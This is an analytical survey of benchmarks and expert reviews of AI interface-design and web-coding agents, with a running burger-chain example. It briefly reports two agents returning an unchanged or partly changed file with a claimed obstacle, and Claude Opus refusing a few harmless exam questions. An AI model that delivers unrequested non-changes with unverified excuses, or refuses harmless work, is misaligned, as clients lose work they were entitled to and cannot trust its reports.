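In the most common test of AI design tools, an expert sees two results and says which is better. Jung, Garcinuno and Mateega (2025) used this test in *UI-Bench* to rank ten prompt-to-interface generators. In August 2025 they gave each tool 30 briefs for projects such as shops, blogs and portfolios. The judges were 194 people with professional UX or web experience. They saw two full pages without the tools' names and answered one question: "Which project would you be more likely to deliver to a client?"

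The judges cast 4,075 votes. Orchids won 67.5% of its comparisons, Figma Make 57.1%, Lovable 54.8%, v0 41.2% and Replit 38.9%, the lowest share. On the rating scale that Jung and colleagues calculated from the votes, the margin of error for Orchids overlaps with that of every tool except v0 and Replit, so its lead over the others is uncertain. Figma Make also worked from shortened briefs, because it accepted only 500 characters. The tools have changed a great deal since, so the ranking doesn't show how current versions compare.

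Jung and colleagues think several of the tools ran on the same models. If so, the differences between them came from what each company built around the model. Weaker tools relied on generic templates, with repetitive grids of cards and the same blue button on many sites. Better tools planned their layouts and used distinctive type and better pictures.

On the question about the client, the judges had to pick one of the two projects even if they would have delivered neither. No human designs were included. The votes can therefore show that Orchids made better-looking sites than Replit, but not that either tool's work met professional standards.

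Votes are also less informative when voters disagree. In *DesignPref* (Peng, Bigham and Wu, 2025), 20 professional designers judged the same 600 pairs of mobile screens, which GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had generated from 100 descriptions. On average, two designers preferred the same screen in 62.4% of pairs. Two people choosing at random would agree half the time, so the designers' agreement was only about a quarter of the way from chance to full agreement: (0.624 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.248.

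This has consequences for any claim that one design is better than another. If a share p of all designers prefers screen A to screen B, two designers picked at random agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)².

An agreement of 62.4% corresponds to a p of about 0.75. A team that asks one designer about such a pair gets the minority view a quarter of the time, and a majority vote of five designers still gets it about 10% of the time. Peng and colleagues report that 28.5% of pairs came near an even split, which appears to mean 12 designers against 8 or closer. If 60% of designers prefer one design, a panel of five will choose the other about 32% of the time. The contest between the ten tools had on average only three votes for each possible pair of sites. Those votes can produce a rough ranking of the tools, but they are weak evidence of whether one particular site is better than another.

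Agreement was highest for forms, at 72%, and fairly high for search pages and lists. For login screens, media players and camera screens, it fell to between 54% and 57%, barely better than chance. The written reasons explain some of the disagreement. The designers shared many concerns, such as readable text and an obvious main button, but weighed them differently. Some preferred a calm screen with few options, while others wanted more information in one view. They also disagreed about dark or light colours and about large decorative pictures.

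For the burger chain, designers' votes are therefore more useful for the checkout form than for the menu page with its photos. If two reviewers disagree about the menu, neither is necessarily mistaken.

Taste explains only part of the disagreement. Peng and colleagues trained a separate model on each designer's own choices, and it predicted that designer's other choices correctly 60% of the time. A single model trained on everyone's choices, with twenty times as much data, was correct 57% of the time, so knowing the individual helped only a little. The researchers also noticed that designers sometimes changed their minds while deciding, so part of the disagreement may come from hesitation between two similar screens. Designers judged one screen to be much better in only about a quarter of comparisons. They would presumably agree more when comparing a competent design with a poor one.

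One remedy is to replace a single overall verdict with separate ratings. *The Human Creativity Benchmark* (2026) has professionals judge AI work on how well it follows the prompt, how usable it is and how attractive it is, because experts may share criteria for some of these qualities and follow personal preference on others.

### Reviews against a real brief

An expert review starts from what a product has to achieve. In *Good from Afar, But Far from Good* (2025), Nielsen Norman Group, a UX consultancy and training company, describes a review it carried out on one of its own projects, a redesign of the profile page for people who had registered for its live online courses. The reviewers tried tools that draw static screens, coding tools that build interactive prototypes, and general chatbots.

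They concluded that the tools could follow instructions towards a general goal but could not weigh one design aim against another without a lot of human guidance. For example, making one item on a profile page more prominent generally makes another less so, and the right balance depends on what people come to the page to do. The tool has only the prompt to judge this from, whereas a designer in the organisation knows it or can ask.

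The reviewers wrote three levels of prompt, and each level left the tool with fewer decisions.

| Prompt | What the person supplied | What the tool still had to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Broad text | The context and goals of the page | Nearly everything, from the content to the style |
| Detailed text | Also the components, the design language and how elements respond to use | Mainly how to arrange the components |
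| Text with design material | Also a photo of a hand sketch, an image of the finished mockup or a link to the Figma frame | Details missing from the sketch, or little beyond reproducing the mockup |

According to Briefly's summary of the evaluation, the reviewers compared the results with the work of the group's own designer. More specific prompts and visual material improved the output, though it still fell short of a thoughtful design. To list the components a page needs, the prompt's author has to know what they are, and if she supplies a mockup, she has already designed the page. By the third level, much of the quality therefore comes from her, and the tool mostly saves her the work of building the page.

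With the burger app, too, a request for an attractive product page leaves the model to decide what matters. If the designer writes that the price must change with the portion, that the spice scale belongs under the description, and that the order button should turn grey when a burger sells out, the page will probably be better, and she will have done much of the detailed design in words.

This review also has weaknesses. It covered only one page, and the reviewers compared the AI designs with a colleague's work on their own product, which they probably recognised. The company also sells training to UX professionals, who would rather hear that the tools require their expertise. The review tested the tools as they were in October 2025.

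A more recent experiment from the same company avoids some of these problems. In *Can AI Generate Good Designs from Raw User Data?* (Nielsen Norman Group, November 2026), Megan Chan and Rachel Banawa asked an AI model to design a form for rebooking a cancelled flight and a checkout for an online shop. In one condition, the model received about 100 raw user comments per task. In another, it received findings and recommendations that a researcher had drawn from the same comments. The researcher had used an AI tool for the analysis but made the final choice of what to include. The task prompt and design system information stayed the same.

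The model produced eight designs for each task in each condition. A human grader scored them against a fixed list of criteria without knowing which condition they came from. As a check, a model judge also scored them, and after calibration it agreed with the human on about 96% of decisions. Designs based on the researcher's findings met 77.9% of the criteria, compared with 69.5% for designs based on raw comments, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

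In the flight task, a few comments contained complaints about loyalty miles. None of the designs made from raw comments showed passengers whether the cancellation would affect their miles, but every design made from the findings did. In the shop task, several people had complained that items disappeared from view during checkout. Fewer than half of the designs made from raw comments kept the items and the total visible at every step, while nearly all of the other designs did.

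The gain was smaller for the shop (5.5 percentage points) than for the flight (11.4). Chan and Banawa suggest this is because the shop prompt described a shopper with a discount code who needed a gift within two days, which already pointed the model to some of the main problems.

The model's input included the complaint about miles in both conditions, but without the researcher's findings, nothing indicated that a complaint from a few people among a hundred deserved space on the screen. This is some evidence against the idea from the GPT-3 workshop that models do poorly at detail because they lack context, since more context did not help here until someone had decided what was important in it. The size of the effect depends on the criteria, because a list that reflects the researcher's priorities would favour designs made from the researcher's findings. Even with those findings, the designs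 missed more than a fifth of the criteria.

### Why the verdicts differ

The models tested by Rusia and colleagues met over 93% of their criteria, while those in Chan and Banawa's experiment met 70% to 78%. The tasks and scoring differed, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the source of the criteria probably explains much of the gap. Rusia and colleagues mostly checked for things the brief had asked for, such as a stated value or a control for a named action. Even there, the most common failures were a missing control for a step in the brief (33%) and sample data with totals that did not add up (26%). The consultancy's list included needs the prompt did not mention. Current models seem very good at supplying what they are asked for but noticeably worse at working out what else the user will need.

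A person who rates a screenshot is unlikely to catch the second kind of failure. The rebooking form that doesn't mention miles looks finished, and a student with no flight to catch would find it clear and efficient. An expert who has read the complaints looks for the missing information about miles. Reviewers can find some other faults only by comparing several screens, such as the contradictory prices for which Huang and colleagues deduct points.

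The UEQ-S also averages eight impressions, so a screen that is clear and pleasant scores well even if it leaves out something essential. A reviewer with a brief may reject the whole design for that omission. The students compared the AI's work with one researcher's prototypes for a system that none of them needed, while the consultancy's reviewers compared it with a design for a page whose purpose they knew well.

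Lay ratings still have some value, because a customer's first impression is also a lay judgement made without a brief, and experts can be wrong about it. Jung and colleagues note that expert taste only moderately matches that of ordinary users. But first impressions are evidence of how a page looks and how easy it seems to use, not of whether it contains what it should.

The burger chain's designers can leave much of the drawing to a model and choose among several versions. They can fix a crowded row or a weak button by editing, but they have to check separately for anything the model left out. Before generating the screens, the team can list what customers complained about and decide which complaints the design must address. They can include this list in the prompt and later check the screens against it. If customers gave up because they could not see when their food would be ready, the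 reviewer has to look for the pickup time on every screen up to payment, even if the screens look good without it.

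## Tests of design agents on professional multi-screen work

Most of the ratings and reviews so far concerned single pages. The screens of an ordering app have to be consistent, so that a burger costs the same on the product page and in the basket. Design agents now draw whole sets of screens in Figma unaided. Researchers test them with benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a fixed scoring method.

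### Copying and changing a single screen

*CANVAS* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) was an early test of agents in Figma. It tested five models from 2024 and 2025 on 598 tasks, each involving a single mobile screen. In 298 tasks, the model received a picture of a screen and had to rebuild it on an empty canvas. In the other 300, it had to change an existing screen, for example by resizing a component, adding a new one or switching the colours from light to dark.

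The researchers scored each result by its similarity to the target screen on four measures: shapes, predicted points of attention, overall meaning, and the position, text and colour of individual parts. When asked to change properties such as size or colour, the models brought the screen closer to the target on all four measures in only 24% to 31% of cases. Across all the editing tasks, GPT-4o left screens slightly further from the target on two of the measures than if it had done nothing. A lower score does not always mean a worse screen, because a single extra line break can shift the predicted points of attention.

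Other mistakes were easy to see. Models drew the wrong number of markers on a map and made text boxes too narrow for their text. They also misused auto layout, the Figma feature that rearranges and resizes a frame's contents when something in it changes. One such mistake pushed an element off the bottom of the screen.

None of these models is current, and copying a finished screen is a different skill from designing one. But newer agents also produced overflowing text and misplaced elements in tests where they worked from a brief, with no picture to copy.

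### Designing a whole app from a brief

FigmaEval, the benchmark behind the Foodgo example, appeared in November 2026. Its 84 tasks require 783 screens in total. For each task, Huang and colleagues give the agent its own copy of a Figma file with four pages. One page contains the brief, the list of screens, the fixed text and data, and the links between screens. The other three hold the brand's colours and typefaces, a few basic components such as a button and a text field, and the pictures, logos and icons. The researchers left out the original designer's layouts, so the agent has to lay out the screens itself.

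Professional designers checked the briefs beforehand for omissions and made sure that quantities, prices and totals matched across screens, so contradictory prices in a finished app most likely came from the agent. Each agent was also instructed to look at a screenshot of every required screen and fix visible problems before finishing.

A program then checked that every screen existed and that none was blank. Designs that failed had to be corrected or redone before scoring, so the scores cover only complete apps. Three model judges scored each app three times on the 22 criteria, and the researchers averaged the nine results. Two of the judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, were also among the eleven contestants.

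Professional designers separately compared pairs of apps made for the same brief, without knowing which models had made them. They could open both Figma files and chose the better app overall. Their ranking broadly agreed with that of the model judges. The table shows the four highest-rated models and the lowest-rated one.

| Model | Votes won | Elo rating | Total score | Layout | File quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
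| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78.0% | 1219.59 | 86.7% | 86.6% | 86.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 68.3% | 1137.98 | 85.7% | 87.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 60.2% | 1077.07 | 81.9% | 76.4% | 79.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 60.0% | 1075.38 | 81.6% | 81.6% | 66.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14.4% | 701.23 | 68.4% | 55.1% | 71.4% |

Elo ratings, best known from chess, turn wins and losses into a scale on which only the differences matter. If two models have ratings R_A and R_B, the predicted chance that a designer prefers A's app is

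P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

For Opus against Astra, the exponent is (1137.98 − 1219.59)/400, or about −0.204. Ten to that power is 0.625, so P is 1/1.625, or about 61.5%. By this estimate, designers would prefer Astra's app in nearly four out of ten direct comparisons, which is unsurprising given how often designers disagree. For Opus against Gemini 3.5 Flash, the same formula gives about 95%.

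The published win rates are all multiples of 1/432, which suggests that each model took part in either 216 comparisons, with a tie counting as half a win, or 432 without ties. With that many votes, the leading models' win rates have a margin of error of roughly four to seven percentage points, so Opus's lead over Astra is probably real, while Sonnet and Sol are level. As in Jung and colleagues' contest, the votes only rank the models against one another.

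### Faults in the finished apps

Huang and colleagues also counted how often particular faults occurred.

| Fault | Share of runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Excess empty space | 70% | A supplied picture is far too small for the area around it |
| Contradictions in data or logic | 68% | A progress bar does not match the number beside it |
| Misalignment or uneven spacing | 65% | The title of a dialog box is off-centre, though its icon and button are not |
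| Overlapping elements | 55% | A picture covers part of the text |
| Overflow or clipping | 54% | Long content is too big for the single screen that holds it |

These figures pool eleven models of very different strength, from Opus to Gemini 3.5 Flash. A program produced them by searching the judges' written comments for mentions of each fault, so one slightly uneven row in a nine-screen app counts as much as a dozen bad ones, and judges' mistaken comments are included.

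The rates are not available for individual models, but the rubric scores show where the best models still lose points. On layout, Opus lost an average of 1.6 points out of 12, and Gemini 3.5 Flash lost 5.4. A judge deducts one point on a layout criterion for a local problem that leaves the content easy to follow, so Opus's loss is equivalent to one or two such deductions per app. On the organisation of information, which covers how an app groups, orders and reconciles its information, Opus lost 2.6 points out of 15 and Gemini 3.5 Flash lost 3.9. Opus therefore lost about 70% fewer points than Gemini 3.5 Flash on layout, but only about a third fewer on organisation. GPT-6 Astra's losses are close to Opus's on both.

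Strong models' mistakes are often small and odd. GPT-6 Astra gave a carousel of customer comments two arrows that both point right, so a user can't tell which one goes back. On a rewards card with a count of four stamps out of eight, it drew eight identical cups. Claude Sonnet 5.5 changed the style of the back button between two screens of the same app. Each mistake is quick to fix once someone notices it, but a reviewer who looks at the screens one at a time would probably miss the change to the back button.

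Every agent had the brief, the data and the brand's components in the same file, and the screen that Astra drew already showed the number of stamps on the rewards card. Such faults therefore cannot come from a lack of context, the explanation suggested by the GPT-3 workshop.

The gap between strong and weak models was widest on screens where several decisions affect one another, such as product details, payments and dashboards. An introductory screen often has one message and one main button, while a burger's product page has to balance the photo, price, portion, spice scale and order button. If the burger chain has little time for checking, that time is best spent on the product and payment screens. A slower or more expensive model is not necessarily a safer choice. Fable 5.1 cost more per app than Opus and scored lower, while GPT-6 Astra came within a point of Opus's total score in much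 less time.

### Screens that look right and files that others can edit

The two leading models differ most in how they organize the Figma file, which doesn't show in the screens themselves. Huang and colleagues scored whether the file's main layers have meaningful names and whether elements that belong together sit inside the same frame. Opus earned 86.4% of the available points and Astra 69.9%.

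These criteria are worth only 4 of the 53 points, but they account for Opus's entire lead in the total score. On the other 49 points, Astra scores 42.6 and Opus 42.5. A team that looked only at screenshots would have little reason to choose one over the other.

The agents' logs show how the files came to differ. In every run, Opus inspected the supplied typography, variables and components before changing anything, whereas GLM-5.3 Flash, Qwen 3.8 Max and Fable 5.1 did so in only 14% to 29% of runs. Opus also often used auto layout, shared styles and reusable components, while both GPT models placed most elements at fixed coordinates.

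If a burger's new name runs to two lines, auto layout moves the description below it down to make room. With fixed coordinates, the second line overlaps the description, and somebody has to move everything beneath it by hand on every screen where the burger appears.

A comparison on another app shows that a design can look good even when its layers are poorly organized. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash scored almost the same for looks, 19.0 and 19.4 points out of 26, but for the arrangement of layers, Sonnet scored 2.00 out of 2 and DeepSeek 0.11. Both drew a tidy section listing the languages that a tour guide speaks. Sonnet put the section in a frame called "Languages", which an editor can find by name and move as a unit. DeepSeek left the heading, labels and bars loose on the screen, so an editor has to select them one by one.

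It is unclear how much this influenced the designers' votes for Opus. They could open the files, but they were judging completeness, organisation, visual quality and usability. The structure of the file hardly matters for a prototype that the team will throw away after testing. If colleagues will maintain the file, it is worth testing it by putting a very long name into a card, moving a section, and changing the main button's colour once to see whether it changes everywhere. If the file fails all three tests, rebuilding it may take less time than repairing it.

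### Revisions and approved work

Clients seldom accept the first version of a design. *DRAFT-Bench* (Pan and Wang, 2026) tests how agents respond to feedback. Its 35 briefs cover brand identities, advertising campaigns, packaging, online-shop images and files for printing. Most of this work is graphic design rather than app design, but the revisions raise the same problems. Some briefs have several versions, for example with and without reference designs, for a total of 43 conditions. The more complex jobs include one to three rounds of scripted feedback, which the agent receives in the same order whatever it produces.

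Pan and Wang compared GPT-6 Astra, running in OpenAI's Codex, with Claude Opus 5.5, running in Claude Code. Astra finished all 43 conditions. Claude finished 35. In the other eight, its first round exceeded the limit of 60 minutes per round. Astra could call an image-generation model, while Claude had to make pictures with code, which may partly explain why it was slower. Because the study compared complete set-ups, its results cannot show which model is better.

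The main analysis covers 32 of the conditions. Every finished result in these conditions received full marks for structure, meaning the required files existed, opened correctly and had the right number, size and format. Gemini 2.5 Pro then checked whether the content of the results met the client's requirements. On the 28 conditions that both systems finished, it found at least one violation in 11 of Astra's results and 5 of Claude's.

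A result can pass the structural check without doing everything the client asked. In one job, the client wanted a larger title and a mark moved to another place. Astra returned a byte-for-byte copy of the original, and Claude changed the title but left the mark where it was. Both files had the right format and size. Both agents told the client that something already occupied the mark's new position.

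The counts of 11 and 5 are a model's judgments, which no expert has confirmed. The judge normally saw at most ten images per job and did not see the explanations in the agents' closing messages. It was also inconsistent. When both agents received the same feedback on a set of six launch images, it excused Astra from delivering all six on the grounds that the client had supposedly not yet chosen a direction. It marked Claude down on the same requirement, although Claude had exported six images and labelled one as provisional. Three of Astra's 11 violations also come from different versions of a single brief.

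Claude had 5 violations and Astra had 11, but Claude's count also leaves out the jobs it never finished. Across all 32 conditions in the main analysis, Claude finished 23 without a violation and Astra finished 19. For someone who needs a result within the hour, the two are closer than one would expect from the violation counts.

#### Keeping one version while restoring another

A brand-identity job included a gift box, a marketplace image and a standee (a free-standing shop display). In a later round, the client asked to keep version 2 of the box and the marketplace image but give the standee the white space it had in version 1. The agent has to find the old standee, copy only its spacing, and leave the two approved items unchanged.

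Neither system produced a new design in the last round. Their latest images were still from version 1, so there was no version 2 of the gift box to preserve. Astra asked for the missing standee files. Claude asked which shop display the client meant and explained how it understood the versions. The script depended on work and decisions that were missing from the earlier rounds.

A careful human designer would probably have asked too, but the judge recorded a violation for Astra in all three versions of this job and for Claude in one of the two it finished. In a small regrading exercise, Pan and Wang scored the quality of the revision separately from the missing prerequisites. Astra's score for one version rose from 40–70 to 60–100, although its files had not changed. The scores are ranges because the judge could not measure every part of the work.

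The agents did better on a single-round job that required them to retouch a photo of a perfume bottle while preserving the bottle, label, cap, colour and framing. The judge found no violation in either result. Protecting approved features seems easier when the agent works from one image and has no history to reconstruct.

Feedback can also call for more work than it mentions. A packaging brief called for five products once the client had chosen a direction. The client chose one and asked for a different shade of lime. Astra applied the new shade to its two-product sample, while Claude delivered all five products. Astra's response is defensible, because the agents were also told to make only the requested change. If a burger chain asks for a warmer red on the product page, it could be just as unclear whether the other eight screens should change, so the chain should say which screens the request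 covers. It should also save each approved version under a clear name and compare the approved screens with the new file after every revision.

Agents were good at asking questions before a job started. In a separate test with simulated customers, Pan and Wang counted a conversation as a success if the agent got at least 80% of the missing information, including every critical item, within eight replies. Astra succeeded in 36 of 39 shared scenarios and Claude in 34. The customers gave fixed answers to suitable questions, and nobody tested whether the resulting briefs led to better designs.

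### How small faults add up

Small fault rates per screen add up, as the nine-screen example at the start showed. Apps in FigmaEval average 9.3 screens. If 5% of screens had a fault and faults were independent, about 38% of apps of that length would contain at least one. For 95% of them to be free of faults, the rate would have to fall to about 0.55%, or one screen in 180.

The same calculation can estimate the rate per screen from the rate per run. If 55% of FigmaEval runs contain an overlap, at 9.3 screens per run, the rate per screen is 1 − 0.45^(1/9.3), or about 8%. The 70% figure for empty space corresponds to about 12% per screen. These are rough averages over strong and weak models, but they show that a tool can draw nine good screens out of ten and still leave a fault in most of its apps.

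Faults are not fully independent, however. An agent that draws a bad button and copies it to every screen has made one mistake, which a designer can repair once if the button is a shared component. Copied faults like this are concentrated in fewer apps than they would be if each screen failed independently. But *MT-Web2Code* (2026) found that coding agents carried early imperfections into later rounds of editing and made them worse.

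A rate per screen also misses contradictions between screens, which could occur in any of the 36 pairs that nine screens form. Links between screens can fail too. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested code for whole mobile apps in *Looks Right, Works Right* and found that every project compiled but that moving between screens was unreliable. To catch such faults, a reviewer has to follow one order through the entire app and check the portion, price and pickup time at each step.

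### Why agents may miss visible faults

The agents in FigmaEval had instructions to inspect their own screenshots, but their finished files still contained off-centre titles and covered text. This may be because the models are poor at seeing such flaws. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 short questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image. The most common errors were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%).

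Checking a layout involves similar judgments, such as whether a title is centred or a picture covers the price. Longer reasoning helped little with images. When the researchers reduced the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its reliability fell by 42.4 percentage points on mathematical and rule-following questions but only 3.1 points on visual ones. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also found consistent weaknesses in models' visual perception, using 2,876 questions that are easy for people.

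The link to design faults is an inference, because neither team tested models on designs the models had made. The scores of the two leading design agents also fit this link poorly. Kelly and colleagues wrote their questions in groups of four slight variations and calculated how often a model would answer all four correctly four times in a row. On the visual groups, the rate was 73.9% for GPT-6 Astra and 51.5% for Claude Opus 5.5. If visual perception were the main limit, Astra's layouts should be much better than Opus's, but its layout score is less than one point higher.

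Opus may compensate by using auto layout, which can centre a title without anyone looking at it, and by reading an element's coordinates from the Figma file as numbers. It also lost some points on the exam because it refused to answer a few harmless questions. While building the exam, the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had failed, so the error rates are too high to apply to ordinary screenshots.

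The exam results also help in deciding whether to generate a faulty screen again. Kelly and colleagues found that about half of the shortfall in reliability came from questions that a model got wrong on all six attempts, and the rest from questions it got wrong only some of the time. If models fail in a similar way when drawing screens, a new attempt will remove some faults, but others will return until somebody changes the brief or repairs the screen by hand.

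Training can reduce visible faults, at least in weak models. Huang and colleagues damaged Figma screens, for example by shifting elements or shrinking text, and had Claude Opus 5 find and repair the damage without telling it what was wrong. They then trained a small Qwen model on records of 1,485 such repairs. In 100 comparisons on new tasks, designers preferred the trained model's work 90 times and the original model's twice. It is unknown whether the same training would help a model as strong as Opus 5.5.

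Until agents check their own work better, the burger chain can use a short script to find many overlaps and overflowing text boxes from the coordinates in the Figma file. A person still has to decide whether an overlap is deliberate, as when a "sold out" label sits on top of a burger's photo.

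## Tests of AI-written web pages and web apps

Finished screens are only drawings, so developers have to write code before anyone can order a burger. The code must show the screens in a browser, add up the basket and keep its contents when the customer goes back to the menu. Researchers test language models on three versions of this work. Reproducing a page from a picture or a design file is the easiest, because the picture or file shows what the result should look like. Building a working site from a description is harder, because the model must also decide how everything looks and behaves. Changing a site over several rounds is harder still, because each new feature can break one that worked before.

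### Copying a design into code

Much of this research starts from Design2Code, a benchmark that Chenglei Si and colleagues released in 2024. A model receives a screenshot of one of 484 real web pages and writes code to reproduce the page. A program then compares a screenshot of the result with the original, using image embeddings for overall visual similarity and separate measures for layout, colour and position.

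This kind of scoring takes little effort and is repeatable, but it covers only how a page looks at one moment and one size, so a payment button that does nothing scores as well as one that works. The task also differs from most real projects, in which developers get the design file and its images as well as a screenshot. Later benchmarks such as *DesignBench* (2025) added editing and repair tasks.

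*Figma2Code* (Gui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this handoff from designer to developer. It gave ten models 213 pages from public Figma files, each with a screenshot, the pictures and icons, and the file's record of every element's position, size and style. It measured how similar the resulting page looked to the design and counted features of the code that make a page hard to adapt. One is absolute positioning, which keeps an element in a fixed spot even when the screen gets narrower. Another is the one-off style value, such as a width of 123 pixels, which a developer has to find and change separately.

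| Model | Visual similarity (maximum 1) | Absolute positioning | One-off style values |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.84 | 14% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.81 | 11% | 25% |
| Grok 4 | 0.80 | 31% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.78 | 10% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 0.74 | 3% | 2% |

The pages that looked closest to the designs generally had more rigid code. Gui and colleagues think this is partly because models copy coordinates and colours straight from the design file. In a test with the model ERNIE 4.5, adding the file's data to the screenshot raised visual similarity from 0.57 to 0.69. An agent the researchers built for the task raised it to 0.80, but absolute positioning rose from 3% to 14%. The fixed coordinates that GPT models use in Figma files also make pages harder to change.

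Different measures of similarity can also give conflicting results. A plug-in in the comparison that converts Figma files by fixed rules, without a language model, produced pages with the smallest average pixel error, 0.12 compared with about 0.19 to 0.22 for the other methods. But it positioned 58% of elements absolutely, so a customer who opened such a page on a small phone would probably have to scroll sideways to find the order button. The researchers inferred that the layouts were rigid from the code and did not resize the pages, so the counts are indirect evidence of how a page behaves on a phone.

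All ten models date from 2025 or earlier. *WebCoder* (Dou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports newer results on Vision2Web, a test in which a model receives screenshots of a site with several pages and must return a project that runs. Claude Opus 4.8 delivered a running project for 65 of the 66 sites, but it scored only 59.1 out of 100 for appearance and 65.9 for passing functional tests.

WebCoder-27B, a smaller model that Dou and colleagues trained for front-end work, averaged 62.4, almost the same as Opus at 62.5. Its average includes zeros for the fifth of the sites it failed to deliver. The sites it did deliver averaged about 78, compared with 63 for Opus, although they may have been the easier ones. An agency might prefer the smaller model if it can discard failed attempts, but not if it needs every site to run.

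### Building a site from a description

Many different sites can satisfy the same written description, so a program has no single original to compare the result with. Researchers instead write criteria for each request, and a model checks the finished site against them by clicking and typing in a browser as a visitor would.

*LiveEvalBench* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 100 requests for games, charts, websites and other projects. One judge started each project (15 points), another read the code (30) and a third used the result in a browser (45). Claude Opus 4.7 came first with 70.7 points out of 90, and Qwen3.5-27B came last with 54.6. The two were 13 points apart in the browser test (32.7 for Opus and 19.8 for Qwen), but only 3 points apart on startup and code quality combined. Even a fairly small model can now write tidy code that starts, but models still lose the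 most points on how the site behaves in use.

These scores are strict, because a site that fails one check loses all the points for that criterion. They are also noisy. When the judges scored each project once, the score for a single request had a standard deviation of about 24 points. Taking the majority verdict of three runs reduced this to about 18. Averaging over 100 requests reduces it to roughly 2, so the benchmark can separate strong models from weak ones, but the score for a single site is unreliable. On individual criteria, the browser judge agreed with the majority of three people 85.7% of the time.

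*Cookie-Bench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) scored 13 models on 1,000 requests, rating function and appearance separately. When the models wrote interactive pages as single HTML files, all 13 scored higher for appearance than for function. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, was also among the most balanced, with 91.4 for appearance and 87.8 for function. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest for appearance, at 93.2, but only 82.2 for function.

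One of the requests was for a Super Mario game. Opus 4.7 wrote a page with all the expected mechanics, and the judge gave it a provisional 8 out of 10 for function without playing it. An agent then played the game, and the recording showed that Mario's jump was too short to clear the first gap. The judge lowered the score only to 7, so a fairly high score for function does not guarantee that visitors can do what they came to do.

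The Cookie-Bench judge agreed with people on which of two results was better in 61.6% of comparisons, about as often as two professional designers agreed about mobile screens in the earlier voting study. Agreement was 56.7% when the judge had only the code and one screenshot, without the recording. The benchmark is therefore good evidence that many models do better on appearance than on function, but poor evidence about which of two closely ranked models is better.

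*EvoGenUI-Bench* (Peng, Xia and colleagues, 2026) shows more clearly how much a judge misses without using the page. A model judge decided whether 240 generated interfaces met their requirements. People had passed half of them, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The judge was right in 87.5% of cases with all the evidence, 78.3% without the screenshot, and 55.0% without the record of an agent using the interface. A designer who approves a web app from screenshots also lacks most of the evidence about whether it works.

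### Borrowing from sites the client likes

Clients often explain what they want by pointing to other sites. The burger chain might ask for the colours of a favourite coffee shop's page and the layout of a rival's menu. The model then has to work out which parts of each example to use, which makes this a different task from copying a page or building one from a description.

Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *RefCraft*, tested nine models on 300 such requests, each with screenshots of one to five reference pages. The agents could look at their own pages and revise them before finishing. The judges then gave each page three scores out of 100: the average over all its requirements (B), how well its essential functions worked (C), and how well it used the references as the client had asked (R). The overall score for a task is the lowest of the three:

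S = min(B, C, R).

A burger menu therefore gets 50 overall if it meets 80% of its requirements and takes orders perfectly but scores 50 for its use of the references. The table shows the averages for five of the models.

| Model | Overall | Requirements (B) | Essential functions (C) | Use of references (R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 52.1 | 75.7 | 94.9 | 57.9 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 49.0 | 73.9 | 85.6 | 62.6 |
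| Grok 4.6 | 48.8 | 73.0 | 81.2 | 66.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 44.6 | 72.1 | 77.8 | 61.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19.0 | 61.5 | 33.4 | 65.0 |

An overall score of 52 is better than it sounds, because one weak score offsets two good ones. GPT-6 Astra's essential functions nearly always worked, but it lost most of its points by using the references in a way the client had not asked for. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed the references better, but its essential functions often failed.

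On average, the nine models were best at taking colours from a reference (92.4), followed by layout (83.1) and components (82.2). They scored 76.1 for typography, 58.8 for the overall character of a page and only 43.6 for interaction. The interaction score may be low partly because the models saw only still pictures of each reference page before and after a click or a scroll. Models did better when the client wanted a feature copied (82.4) than when the client wanted it adapted to a new purpose (75.5), which is the more common reason for showing a designer an example.

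Two failures illustrate these numbers. Kimi K3 made a polished, working timeline of news stories, but put the stories in a single centred column when the client had asked for two columns across the full width. Anyone who compares the page with the request can see that mistake. Grok 4.6 made a step sequencer, a tool for building rhythms, that followed the references well, but its save function did not keep the user's edits. Someone has to change a rhythm, save it and reopen it to discover that fault.

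### Changing a site over several rounds

Few sites are finished after one request. EvoGenUI-Bench has 150 tasks, each consisting of a first version and four successive changes. A model passes a round only if it meets the latest request and everything from earlier rounds that still applies also works. Claude Opus 4.7, the best of eight models, passed 74.9% of rounds but passed all five in only 37.3% of tasks. If success in each round were independent, the second figure would be about 23%. It is higher because failures concentrate in the harder tasks.

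Interfaces that read and changed data in an outside system were the most difficult. Opus passed all five rounds in 52% of tasks that mainly presented information, but in only 20% of those with outside data. The burger app is of this second kind, because it has to send orders to the kitchen and track what has sold out. The tasks with outside data also had about four times as many requirements per round, so the outside data may not be the only reason they were harder.

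Peng and colleagues examined 110 cases in which a model failed a round immediately after passing one. In 58, something that had worked stopped working. In the other 52, earlier features still worked but the model did not satisfy the new request. A developer who checks only the latest change would therefore miss a large share of these failures.

Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *FRONTALK*, measured this loss directly, in conversations of ten rounds each. Their forgetting rate compares two totals:

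forgetting rate = 1 − (earlier tests that pass at the end) / (earlier tests that passed right after their own round).

If 40 tests passed when the model first built the features and 32 still pass at the end, the rate is 20%. Because the formula compares totals, a feature the model repairs later can cancel out one it loses, so the rate may understate the true losses.

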